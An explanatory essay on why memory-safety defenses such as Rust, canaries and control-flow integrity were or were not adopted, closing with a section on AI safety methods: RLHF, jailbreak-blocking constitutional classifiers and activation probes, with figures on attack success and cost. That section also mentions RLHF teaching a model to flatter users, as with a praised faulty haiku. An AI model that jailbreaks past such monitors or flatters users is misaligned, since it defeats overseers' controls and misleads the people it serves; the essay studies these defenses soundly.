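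## Memory-safe languages in existing systems, 2015–2026

CHERI can protect existing C code once developers recompile it for a new chip. A memory-safe language prevents most of the same errors on existing chips, but developers must write the code in that language. Lisp already managed memory automatically by about 1960, and most application programmers now work in Java, JavaScript, Python or another memory-safe language. Yet operating systems and browsers, which attackers target most, stayed in C and C++.

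Most safe languages depend on a garbage collector, which uses extra memory and may pause the program at a bad moment. A kernel also has to manage the machine's memory before a garbage collector can run. In the 2000s Microsoft Research wrote Singularity, an experimental operating system, mostly in a variant of C#, but Microsoft never made it a product.

### The Ada mandate

The US Defense Department tried to solve the problem by mandating a single language. In the 1970s its projects used hundreds of programming languages, so it held a competition to design a replacement, which it named Ada. Ada checks array bounds at run time and doesn't need a garbage collector, but a programmer who frees memory by hand can still cause a use-after-free bug.

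The US Department of Defense began to require Ada for important new military software in the 1980s. From June 1991, a law required Ada in all the department's software where it was cost-effective, although projects could apply for exemptions. Early Ada compilers were slow and expensive. Commercial developers mostly chose C and later C++, so those languages had more tools, libraries and programmers. The department also increasingly wanted to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own. It dropped the mandate in 1997, after a National Research Council study recommended narrowing it.

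Ada is still used in aircraft and railway signalling. The Defense Department was a big enough customer to make its contractors write Ada, but this did not create wide demand for the language among other developers.

### How Rust prevents a use after free

Rust began as the personal project of Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla. Mozilla later sponsored it, and version 1.0 came out in May 2015. The next year Firefox included its first Rust component, which reads video files.

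In Rust, every value has one owner, and the program frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. At any moment the compiler allows either any number of references that only read the value or a single one that can change it. Kayssel's *Rust Security Code Review* has a short example of code that breaks this rule:

```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
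let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);
println!("{}", first);
```

The second line borrows the first number in the list for reading. The third line adds a number to the list, which requires borrowing the list for writing. The last line still uses `first`, so the two borrows overlap and the compiler rejects the program.

A C++ compiler accepts the equivalent code. If the list has no spare room, adding a number moves the list to a larger block of memory and frees the old one. `first` then points to freed memory, so the last line causes a use-after-free error. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the Rust version compiles, because the program has finished with `first` before the list changes.

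Rust's compiler checks ownership before the program runs, so these checks add no running time and Rust needs no garbage collector. Array indexes still need a check at run time unless the compiler can prove they are in bounds. A C++ program can call a Rust library much as it calls a C library, so a team can add one Rust component to an old program. Fil-C protects existing C and C++ code, but it requires a garbage collector and recompiled libraries.

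Code that can't follow the ownership rules, for example because it controls hardware or calls a C function, has to go in an `unsafe` block.

### Android leaves its old code alone

Android's developers began to prioritize safe languages for new code around 2019. They did not plan to rewrite their tens of millions of lines of C and C++. Google (2024) argued that using safe languages for new code would still reduce the number of vulnerabilities quickly, because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. Developers gradually find and fix the errors in older code.

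If λ is the average lifetime of a vulnerability, the share that remains after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

Google simulated a project like Android, using an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years. With that lifetime, a codebase with 100 hidden vulnerabilities and no new ones would have about 67 left after one year, 45 after two and 14 after five. New code would therefore have 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from an academic study of open-source projects, the ratio is 3.4.

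Android's record fits this prediction. In the table below, the 2019 and 2022 counts come from Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), the 2022 share from LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)*, and the 2025 share from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). The other figures are from Google's 2024 post.

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android | Share of all vulnerabilities |
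|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

The memory-safety share also fell partly because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. The figures imply about 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and 114 in 2024. If that number had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share would still have fallen to about 34%, so most of the decline came from a drop in memory-safety vulnerabilities.

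Rust's contribution to the decline is harder to determine. The safe languages in these figures include Java and Kotlin, and Google was also making its old C++ code safer. Google cautioned in 2022 that correlation doesn't necessarily mean causation. The decay formula has another weakness. Researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime only if someone finds it, so the average omits errors that have gone unnoticed for fifteen years.

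A recent Android flaw shows the kind of risk that remains under this strategy. Android's security bulletin for November 2026 fixed 216 flaws, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). The worst was a heap overflow in C++ code that makes preview images, which an attacker might exploit without any action by the user. The file dates from 2017, but it is unclear when the error was introduced. About 44% of active Android devices run versions that no longer receive fixes, so the number of old vulnerabilities on those phones does not fall.

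### One near miss in 5 million lines

Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, compared the one potential vulnerability in Android's 5 million lines of Rust with a historical density of about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++. The Rust figure is 0.2 per million lines, about 5,000 times lower, though he claimed only that it was more than 1,000 times lower.

A ratio based on one error is uncertain, but if Google had missed five more, the density of errors in the Rust code would still be about 800 times lower. A bigger problem is that people have had many more years to find errors in the C and C++ code. Even so, the Rust code would need to contain a very large number of undiscovered errors to close a gap of this size.

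At the old density, 5 million lines would contain about 5,000 errors.

The one known error was a buffer overflow in an `unsafe` part of CrabbyAVIF, a library that decodes images. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks. Even if Google had released the faulty code, the overflow would not have been exploitable on most phones, because Android's memory allocator puts inaccessible pages around large objects, and the program would have crashed when it reached one. Google therefore keeps its older defenses.

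Rust also seems to save Google work. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in code review. Developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison covers only Google's own Android developers, many of whom use both languages, but it can't fully separate the effect of the language from that of the task, since changing an old C++ component may be harder than changing a new Rust one. If even part of the saving is real, Rust is unusual among the defenses in this history, most of which slowed developers down or left their work unchanged.

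Google spent a considerable amount before the savings came. It built tools to connect Rust with C++, trained its developers and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for work on compatibility between the two languages.

The same approach works for small, exposed parts of old programs. Chromium replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data with Rust versions. The Pixel 10's modem runs tens of megabytes of compiled C and C++, and BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) describes Google adding a Rust parser for DNS replies, which translate website names into addresses. Attackers can reach parsers like these remotely, so they are a sensible place to start.

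### Rust in the Linux kernel

Linux 6.1, released in December 2022, included the kernel's first Rust code as an experiment. Some maintainers objected that a second language would make the kernel harder to maintain, because a change to a C interface could break the Rust code that uses it. At their annual meeting in 2025, the leading maintainers declared the experiment over and Rust a permanent part of the kernel.

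Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, explained his support for Rust in the kernel at the Rust Week conference in 2026. According to a press report reposted by SoylentNews, he said that most kernel bugs are small mistakes such as an unchecked error or a forgotten lock, and that Rust would remove 60% of them. The figure is his estimate, but he has read the kernel's security reports since 2005. The kernel's Rust interfaces let a programmer reach shared data only by taking its lock, and the compiler adds the unlock automatically, so programmers don't need a static analyzer to search for missing unlocks.

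Kroah-Hartman also said that Rust makes code easier to review, because maintainers can focus on what a change is supposed to do. He trusted the people behind the project, who had done the work. The grsecurity developers had refused to do that kind of work unpaid, and GCC's maintainers had waited years for someone to do it for canaries.

When asked whether developers should rewrite existing kernel code, he answered, "No, we don't want rewrites". He made an exception for people who maintain the code. Android's developers, for example, have written a Rust version of Binder, which passes messages between programs, and plan to delete the C version once the Rust version has all its features.

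He didn't claim that Rust prevents every memory error. One of the first Rust components in the kernel, which displays a QR code after a crash, could write past the end of a buffer because part of the code never checked the buffer size it was given.

### What governments asked for

The US National Security Agency advised organizations to use memory-safe languages in 2022. In December 2023, agencies from five governments, including the United States and Britain, asked software companies to publish plans for moving to them. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* notes that the US government has called the use of memory-unsafe languages a threat to national security.

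In October 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI asked companies whose products support critical infrastructure to publish a plan by 1 January 2026 for removing memory-safety vulnerabilities, starting with the most exposed code, such as code that handles network traffic. The guidance is voluntary and exempts products whose support would end before 2030. It asks for less than the Ada mandate did, since a company can meet it by publishing a plan without having moved any code to a memory-safe language. Unlike the Ada mandate, it doesn't prescribe one language, and it came when companies were already choosing Rust for their own reasons.

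### What holds other industries back

Google can train its own developers and build missing tools. Companies that make cars, aircraft and medical devices have an additional problem, because they must document that their software meets safety standards. *安全性最優先のシステムにRustが選ばれる理由 Rustプロジェクト調査* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarizes the Rust Project's interviews with engineers in these industries.

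Some companies already sell products that run Rust code. One that makes equipment for intensive care units writes all its product code in Rust. A robotics engineer said the compiler now does 90% of the checks that his team used to need separate stack-analysis tools for.

The difficulties were mostly with the software around the language. Rust programmers usually rely on many small libraries written by others, but those libraries are hard to justify to a safety assessor. One team leader at a car supplier wraps them in a layer that makes them easier to replace later, and aerospace companies often want to control every line of code. Safety teams also like to keep the same compiler for years, while library authors write for the latest one, so the teams spend time finding older library versions that work with their compiler.

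These industries need a test-coverage measure that an effort tried to add to Rust's compiler, but the work stalled because companies did not stay involved. StackGuard and Checked C had also suffered from having too few maintainers.

### Cheaper rewriting

Google's strategy assumes that rewriting old code is not worth the effort, but AI may make it worthwhile. DARPA's TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) program supports tools that combine program analysis with language models. Hall (2026) explains in *Ghosts in the Silicon* that a translation has to behave like the original on legitimate inputs, run about as fast, and look like code a skilled Rust programmer would write.

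Hall reproduces an example from a talk by Dan Wallach, who was working on the program at DARPA. A C program copies a password into an 8-byte buffer with strcpy, so a long input can overwrite the variable that records whether the password was correct. The Rust translation omits the buffer and compares the input directly with the password.

In the example, even the correct password overflows the buffer by one byte, because it has eight characters plus a closing zero byte. A tool that reproduced the C program exactly would also reproduce the overflow. To avoid this, the tool has to infer what the programmer meant, and those inferences are harder to check in a large program.

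People are already using AI to rewrite real software. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images. In July 2026 AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. The speed of a port is weak evidence of its quality, because a translator can move old pointer code into `unsafe` blocks, errors included.

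Agents are also writing more new Rust. In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) quotes an engineer's claim that Meta's staff had written twice as much Rust so far that year as in the previous nine years combined. Matsakis, one of Rust's designers, thinks the compiler helps agents by immediately rejecting many of their mistakes. He acknowledges his bias, and has also seen agents pass several tests and then completely misunderstand the program's logic.

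A rewrite can also introduce new errors. The Rust consultancy corrode describes one in a Rust version of the standard Unix utilities. The `install` command deleted any old file at the destination and then created a new one under the same name. Between the two steps, an attacker with access to the directory could create a link to another file under that name, and a privileged user's command would then write to that file. Both steps are memory-safe, so the compiler did not reject the code.

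AI audits find such problems in Rust too. One audit of Rust packages confirmed 63 findings by reproducing each one (Openwall, 2026). They included crashes and two bugs in Chromium's Rust image code.

### Errors in Rust's standard library

Safe Rust code relies on the standard library, which contains a lot of `unsafe` code. In November 2026, *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reported that Microsoft's FORGE Lab had used an AI system to find several memory errors in the library. Some could affect a program written entirely in safe Rust.

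Bae groups the causes into three kinds of misplaced trust. In the first, `unsafe` code assumes that a function it calls won't panic (Rust's term for stopping on an error). If the function panics while a library routine is halfway through moving an object, the cleanup code may find two copies of the object and free the same memory twice. In the second, the library trusts code supplied by its user, such as a comparison function that gives inconsistent answers. In the third, it trusts the underlying system.

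These errors are a more serious objection to Rust than a mistake in one program's `unsafe` block, because they can affect even developers who never use `unsafe`. But they are in a shared library, so a single fix there helps everyone. Developers still have to recompile and redistribute their programs to pass on the fix, because Rust programs normally contain their own copy of the library.

The number of such reports is not directly comparable with the number for C, because Rust's developers treat a library as faulty if any safe program could use it to cause a memory error, even if no real program does. With a C library, the calling program would usually be considered at fault. Kobzol (2026) warns in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* that people who compare published vulnerability counts often overlook this difference.

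The Rust Project aims to fix every known flaw in the language's type system, so that only `unsafe` code can cause memory errors. A separate effort, begun in November 2024, is trying to prove that the standard library's code has no memory errors. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, this effort has about 34,000 functions to cover, and a new version of the library comes out every six weeks.

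## What predicted adoption

In their 2013 survey, Szekeres and colleagues concluded that defenses with an overhead above roughly 10% rarely become widely used in production. They added that some people in industry want the average overhead below 5%, and cited the rules of Microsoft's BlueHat Prize. They named performance and "especially compatibility problems" as the main barriers to adoption.

Microsoft created the prize to attract new mitigations for memory errors, with $200,000 for the winner. Practicality counted for 30% of the score, robustness for 30% and impact for 40% (Moussouris, 2011). A practical entry had low overhead, for example at most 5% in processor time and memory, and broke no existing applications. Microsoft received 20 entries (Microsoft, 2012).

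### A limit drawn from known outcomes

The survey compares 14 defenses. Four were in use in 2013, and all four had an average overhead of about 0%. The other ten ranged from 5%, for a simple software shadow stack, to 116%. Any limit between 0 and 5% would separate the two groups, while a limit of 10% would misclassify the shadow stack. Szekeres and colleagues already knew which defenses had succeeded when they chose their limit, so only later cases can test it.

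PointGuard (2003) is one of two failed defenses that show why the survey gives so much weight to compatibility. It came from Crispin Cowan, who had led the work on StackGuard. PointGuard encrypts every pointer in memory and decrypts it just before use. If P is the pointer and K is the program's secret key, memory holds P ⊕ K. An attacker who overwrites the pointer without knowing K sends the program to an unpredictable address. But the program uses the same K for all pointers, so an attacker who leaks one encrypted pointer and knows its true value can compute K. According to the survey, though, PointGuard failed to spread mainly because it was neither source nor binary compatible. An unmodified library that received an encrypted pointer would treat it as an ordinary address.

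Write integrity testing (WIT), from 2008, had an average overhead of 10%. It works in three steps:

1. The compiler determines which objects each write in the program could legitimately reach, and gives each group of objects a number.
2. As the program runs, it records the number of each object in a separate table.
3. Before a write, the program checks that the object's number matches the one for that write.

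If a buffer has the number 3 and the isAdmin variable has the number 4, a write meant for the buffer can't change isAdmin, even if it overflows. WIT also checks indirect calls. But like the original control-flow integrity, it works badly with unmodified libraries and separately compiled modules. The survey attributed WIT's failure to this poor compatibility rather than to its overhead.

### The limit after 2013

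The 10% limit has held up as a ceiling for production software, since none of the defenses described so far became a general default there with an average slowdown clearly above it. AddressSanitizer is far slower and very popular, but developers use it for testing.

It is much less useful for predicting which of the lower-overhead defenses will spread. Position-independent programs had an overhead of 2–4% on 64-bit machines, and most Linux distributions still took years to adopt them. Ubuntu then accepted an overhead of 5–10% on 32-bit machines. Chrome's site isolation increased memory use by 9–13%, well over the BlueHat limit. After Spectre, Chrome also shipped temporary compiler changes that slowed some programs by up to 15%.

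In its criteria for a later reward program, Microsoft (2015) also stopped judging performance by a single number, explaining that it could not reduce performance to one permitted percentage. It looked at processor time, elapsed time, memory and code size, preferably in real tasks such as visiting popular websites. The compatibility requirements were stricter. A defense had to work with every existing application or be opt-in, and a protected program still had to load on older versions of Windows. Control Flow Guard, which Microsoft had shipped ten months earlier, follows these rules closely.

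The survey was less accurate about processors. It left out defenses that needed new hardware because "adding new features to the hardware is unrealistic". But Intel announced MPX the same year, and shadow stacks, pointer authentication and memory tagging followed. The remark was reasonable for a university team working without a chipmaker, and Linux took seven years to support Intel's shadow stack for ordinary programs. The survey also claimed that hardware support makes the overhead of a defense negligible. That was true of non-executable memory, but programs using MPX ran 50–150% slower.

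### Thirteen cases compared

The years in the last column are approximate, because both the first proposal and the first default are partly matters of judgment.

| Defense | Overhead | Source changes | Who could switch it on | Who paid | Trigger | Years from proposal to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Under 0.5% (strong option) | None | Compiler and system makers | OpenBSD, Microsoft, Red Hat, Google | None | 5 (OpenBSD), 9 (Ubuntu) |
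| Non-executable memory | About 0% with hardware support | None for most programs | System makers | System makers, chipmakers | Windows worms | 4 (Windows' own programs) |
| Random library addresses | About 0% | None | System makers | System makers | None | 4 (Linux) |
| Random program addresses | 2–4% on 64-bit, 10% on 32-bit | Few | System makers | System makers | None | 14 (Fedora), 15 (Ubuntu) |
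| Bounds-checking compilers | 60–67% (Baggy Bounds, SoftBound) | None or few | Each program's developers | Research groups | None | No default after 29 |
| Static analysis | None after release | Bug fixes | Each employer | Each employer | None | No general default |
| Fuzzing | None after release | A short test function | Each project | Google, for OSS-Fuzz | Heartbleed | No general default |
| Site isolation | 9–13% more memory | 450,000 lines in Chrome | Browser makers | Google | Spectre | 12 (from Tahoma, 2006) |
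| Control-flow integrity | 16% (2005 prototype) | Few | Microsoft on Windows, each project on Linux | Microsoft, Google | None | 9 (coarse form, Windows) |
| Intel MPX | 50–150% | Few | Each program's developers | Intel | None | Never |
| Memory tagging | "Minimal", according to Apple | Few | Apple on iPhones | Apple | Spyware | 7 (iPhone system software) |
| CHERI | 15% on Morello | Under 0.03% of lines in one large port | Chipmakers and developers together | DARPA, UK government, Arm | None | No default after 16 |
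| Rust | None for ownership checks | New code in a new language | Each project | Google, for Android | None | No general default |

The fourth column matches the last one most closely. Defenses eventually became defaults when a system or browser maker could switch them on for everybody, but not when each project or employer had to act. Control-flow integrity fits both parts of this pattern, since nearly all of Windows has it but less than 1% of Debian and Ubuntu files do.

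This explanation overlaps with compatibility. A system maker can switch on a defense for other people's programs only if those programs keep working, so many more people have to agree to an incompatible defense. Thirteen hand-picked cases can't separate the two causes properly, but together they explain adoption better than overhead does.

### What a 5% slowdown costs

Suppose a company has 100,000 servers, all fully loaded with work limited by the processor. If a defense makes every job take 5% longer, the company needs 105,000 servers for the same work. If each server costs $10,000, the extra 5,000 cost $50 million. If each uses 500 watts, they consume about 22 million kilowatt-hours a year, which costs about $1.75 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 10% slowdown would double these costs.

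If the programs spend only a fifth of their time computing and the rest waiting, the same defense slows them by about 1%. The company then needs 1,000 more servers, which cost $10 million. This is why Microsoft wanted measurements from real tasks as well as processor-heavy benchmarks.

A phone owner would hardly notice the same 5% overhead, since a one-second calculation would take 50 milliseconds longer. The server company can see the full cost in its budget, but it can't see the attacks that the defense prevented, and its customers would have borne some of the losses from those attacks. A company with this many servers also has good reason to make a defense faster, because reducing the overhead from 5% to 4% saves it $10 million, enough to pay for a lot of engineering. Smaller companies can benefit from that work if the result goes into a shared compiler or kernel.

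### Control, partial benefits and origin

Control over the compiler and operating system speeds up adoption. Microsoft shipped canaries four years before GCC did, and Apple deployed pointer authentication as soon as its own chip supported it. But a company with that control may still have no reason to act. Router and camera manufacturers could enable canaries and address randomization without anyone's permission, and most don't. Microsoft compiled most of a Windows preview with its more precise control-flow checks, then dropped them.

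A defense is also more likely to be adopted if it is useful before everyone has it. A canary protects one function even when others have none. Firefox's developers could confine one library at a time with RLBox, and a Rust parser removes memory errors from the part of a program that handles untrusted files. A single library at a fixed address can undo much of the benefit of address randomization, but randomization still spread because system makers could switch it on with almost no overhead. A partial benefit seems to matter most when many developers must each decide whether to adopt a defense.

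Whether a defense came from academics or practitioners predicts very little about its adoption. University researchers invented canaries and fuzzing, a hobbyist wrote PaX, and a Google engineer wrote AFL. PointGuard and StackGuard even came from the same group. The successful designs all had someone who turned them into code that a production project would accept, as Richard Henderson did for GCC's canaries. Szekeres and colleagues noted that many research tools were not publicly available, and urged researchers to build their defenses into GCC and LLVM.

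### Official requirements

Governments have tried to create demand by setting security standards. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, traces these efforts to the 1960s, when several users began to share one computer and defense agencies worried about their classified data. Many experts were sure the answer was to set standards and test products against them. Baker considers the result "at best a partial success".

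The main US attempt to improve security through official pressure was the Orange Book of 1983, which graded operating systems from D to A1. Grade C2 required access controls and a record of users' actions. Grades B1 and above also required systems to label classified data and keep it from people without clearance. The standard didn't cover canaries or bounds checks, so it is evidence only about official pressure in general.

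Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the standard's creators expected manufacturers to start at the C2 rating and quickly move up. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security product that year because too few customers wanted it, and IBM gave away a B2 system it had built. Few government agencies bought such systems, and commercial customers had no use for the labels.

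The government then concentrated on the lower grade, C2. A 1987 policy required it for national security information, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations, which had been between two and six a year before 1994, rose to 17 that year, although some were repeat evaluations of the same product. Most manufacturers could meet C2 with their standard products, but overhead kept at least one product below it. IBM's engineers thought that ensuring new files contained no deleted data would slow their security product too much, and it received only a C1.

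Passing the evaluation also became a goal in itself. Manufacturers wrote design documents for the evaluators, and their own developers didn't use them. By the late 1990s it was clear that evaluated products withstood attacks no better than others. In *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*, Schneier (2001) attributed the standards' weak commercial uptake to expensive testing, the small number of laboratories and grades that didn't suit civilian customers.

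Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its release and later worked at Microsoft, thinks its disadvantages outweighed its benefits. He accepts that C2's features are common today, but it is unclear whether manufacturers would have added them anyway. As with the Ada mandate, the government could make its suppliers comply but was too small a customer to change what everyone else bought. Standards can also be hard to correct. Microsoft's overview under the same title reports that experts from eight fields, including Baker, found early choices in testing rules hard to undo.

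### Do attacks drive adoption?

Canaries, address randomization and control-flow integrity became defaults without one obvious incident. The first stack canary appeared nine years after the Morris worm used an overflow in 1988. These cases count against the view that industry acts only after an attack, though five of the thirteen defenses in the table have no default and no trigger, which seems to support it.

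KAISER is the strongest evidence that a trigger matters. When a team led by Daniel Gruss at Graz University of Technology in Austria designed it in 2017, operating systems kept the kernel's memory in every program's page table and marked it as off limits. This saved time because the processor didn't have to change tables whenever a program called the kernel. But an attacker could time certain operations to find out where the kernel was, which defeated the randomization of its address. To stop this, KAISER gives each program two page tables. While the program runs, the processor uses a table that leaves out all of the kernel except the small part needed to enter it, then switches to the full table on entry.

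Gruss posted a patch for Linux in May 2017, but the kernel's maintainers did not merge it. Meanwhile, researchers privately told Intel about Meltdown, an attack that makes the processor read kernel memory before it enforces the ban on doing so. KAISER happened to block Meltdown too, because it removes most of the kernel from the table. That autumn Dave Hansen of Intel posted a reworked version, which other kernel developers improved. The maintainers merged it as page-table isolation at the end of December, days before Meltdown became public on 3 January 2018. It was on by default for affected processors.

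The Graz team had measured an overhead of 0.28%. Hansen gave 5% as typical and about 30% for a network test that called the kernel constantly. Linux's developers had spent years avoiding much smaller slowdowns, but they accepted these within months. Nobody had reported criminals using Meltdown, so what prompted the change was a demonstration of the attack and a date for publishing it. Microsoft and Apple made similar changes to their systems.

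Return-oriented programming had the opposite history. Hovav Shacham published it in 2007, and by 2011 working exploits used it to bypass non-executable memory. In 2012 all three BlueHat Prize finalists were still proposing ways to obstruct it (Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft announces finalists of BlueHat Prize*). One checked where return instructions led, another looked for suspicious calls to certain functions, and the third used existing processor features to detect abnormal jumps. Control Flow Guard, introduced in 2014, didn't check returns. Linux didn't support Intel's shadow stack for ordinary programs until 2023, sixteen years after Shacham's paper.

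Real attackers used return-oriented programming, so a lack of attacks can't explain the delay. One difference from Meltdown is that return-oriented programming first requires a memory error, and vendors could fix those one at a time. They also already had address randomization, which stopped the technique unless something leaked an address. Meltdown required no software bug, and vendors had no partial defense against it. A few kernel developers could also deploy page-table isolation against Meltdown without anyone recompiling a program, while a reliable shadow stack against return-oriented programming required new processors and changes to other software. An attack seems to speed up adoption mainly when a compatible defense is nearly ready, as site isolation was before Spectre.

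### Widely used and still easy to get around

Adoption is weak evidence of how much protection a defense gives. *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations* (Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert, 2026) examines how defenses fail when their designers' assumptions no longer hold. It represents memory-corruption attacks as a graph in which each node is something an attacker can do and each edge is an action that leads to it. A defense removes some of the edges. A program then checks which of six outcomes the attacker can still reach, from leaking data to running any code.

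Researchers modeled 40 defenses to see which of six attack outcomes each one leaves possible. Almost every computer enforces the rule that memory can't be both writable and executable, but that rule alone leaves all six possible. SoftBound and CCured, which hardly anyone uses, prevent all six if their assumptions hold. WIT leaves all six possible, so industry lost less by ignoring it than its description as a strong, low-overhead defense suggests. The model considers only whether an attack route exists, so it can't show how much harder a defense makes an attack.

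Two good defenses can also protect less in combination than either does alone. Jacobs and colleagues cite a study of C and C++ programs that used control-flow integrity and had been partly rewritten in Rust. The Rust code had no checks on its indirect calls, because Rust's rules normally keep function pointers intact. An overflow in the remaining C code could overwrite one of those pointers, and the Rust code would then jump wherever the attacker wanted. The control-flow check could have caught that jump if the whole program had been in C, and a program entirely in safe Rust would not have had the overflow. Replacing C code still removes errors, but a program moved to Rust in stages needs compatible checks in both languages until the move is complete.

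Defaults on one kind of processor don't automatically carry over to another. According to the same survey, Nvidia's graphics processors probably have memory errors similar to those on ordinary processors, yet lack even basic protections that ordinary processors have had for two decades. Researchers have shown an attack that changes a program's code in a graphics processor's memory. Non-executable and read-only memory are among the most widely adopted defenses, but only on processors where system makers switched them on.

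## AI safety methods as cheap defaults or costly redesigns

Similarly, companies that train large AI models can add some protections to an existing model, but would have to build the model differently to use others. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that developers used adversarial training on almost all leading models but made little use of interpretability or formal verification in production. Adversarial training means collecting prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to handle them properly. Interpretability means studying a model's internal computations to find out how it produces its answers, and formal verification means proving mathematically that a model meets a safety condition.

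Adversarial training fits into work that developers already do, and every added example can help a little. Formal proofs don't yet scale to large models, and they hold only if a model's real use matches the conditions of the proof. As in computer security, a widely used defense isn't necessarily a strong one. The report cites a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

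Researchers call what a safety method costs its developer in computation, engineering effort, delay or lost performance its **safety tax**.

### Safety training that also sells

The most common form of safety training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. RLHF adds nothing to the cost of running the finished model.

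RLHF also makes the model more useful. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that it makes a model better at following instructions and reduces insults, which companies want to avoid anyway. A company would therefore pay for RLHF even if it had no interest in catastrophic risks. Few of the security defenses had this advantage, though Rust may be an exception at Google, where it seems to save developers time.

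Human ratings are an imperfect guide to good behavior. People like praise, so training a model on their ratings can produce flattery. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model that praises a user's haiku without mentioning that it has the wrong number of syllables.

### Classifiers that became cheaper

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. To block jailbreaks, Anthropic built separate models that monitor each conversation for topics such as chemical weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the first version works:

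1. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what isn't. The model may explain the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not how to purify restricted ones.
2. A language model uses the list to generate many harmless and harmful conversations, including translated and disguised ones.
3. Anthropic trains one classifier on users' inputs and another on the model's answers.
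4. The second classifier updates its estimate with each new token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer if it seems likely to become harmful.

In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on an early prototype, no one found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a field. But the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked over 95% of test attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was only 19 additional refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

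Sharma and colleagues considered the system practical. A year later, another Anthropic team with some of the same members wrote that its overhead and refusals had limited its "deployment viability". The overhead was more than twice the rough 10% limit for security defenses.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the question and answer together. This made disguised requests easier to recognize but needed 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, they screened every conversation with a simpler check and passed only the suspicious ones to that classifier.

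The cheap check is an activation probe. As a model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers called activations. If x is this list, the probe computes

p = σ(w·x + b),

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The developer finds w and b by training on labelled examples. The probe is cheap because the model has to compute x anyway. For one 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

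In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of queries to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation and an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original system, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.073% for the previous system, which would make the drop about a third. An intermediate version flagged fewer queries than the final one, at 0.036%, but needed about eight times as much computation.

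The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper. Attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous system. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

### What a small refusal rate means at scale

Suppose a service answers 100 million queries a day and spends $1 billion a year running its models. With the 2025 classifiers, it would spend another $237 million a year and refuse 380,000 more queries a day. With the successor, it would spend about $10 million more and refuse 50,000.

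Suppose also that 1,000 of the daily queries are real attempts to get dangerous information, and that the successor catches 950 of them. The other 49,050 refusals, 98% of the total, are mistakes. Coverity's customers stopped trusting a static analyzer when about 30% of its reports were wrong, but they had to read those reports themselves, whereas a classifier's mistakes are spread over millions of people. Someone who sends 20 queries a day would get a wrongful refusal about once every 100 days, compared with once every 13 days under the older system.

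This assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, which they probably aren't. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A chemist might therefore get refusals every week while most other users never see one.

### Probes in Gemini

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, explain that these requests are hard to detect because they look much like ordinary programming or defensive security work. When they set the probe's threshold, they gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms on unrelated requests. Google's static-analysis team had similarly learned the importance of avoiding false alarms when developers ignored its warnings.

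A monitor as large as the main model could double the cost of running it. Kramár and colleagues' best probe had an error rate similar to a full language model's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When they used a language model for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, the two together made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Training on long prompts was more than ten times as expensive, so the team instead changed how the probe combines its scores for different parts of the text. This helped with long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

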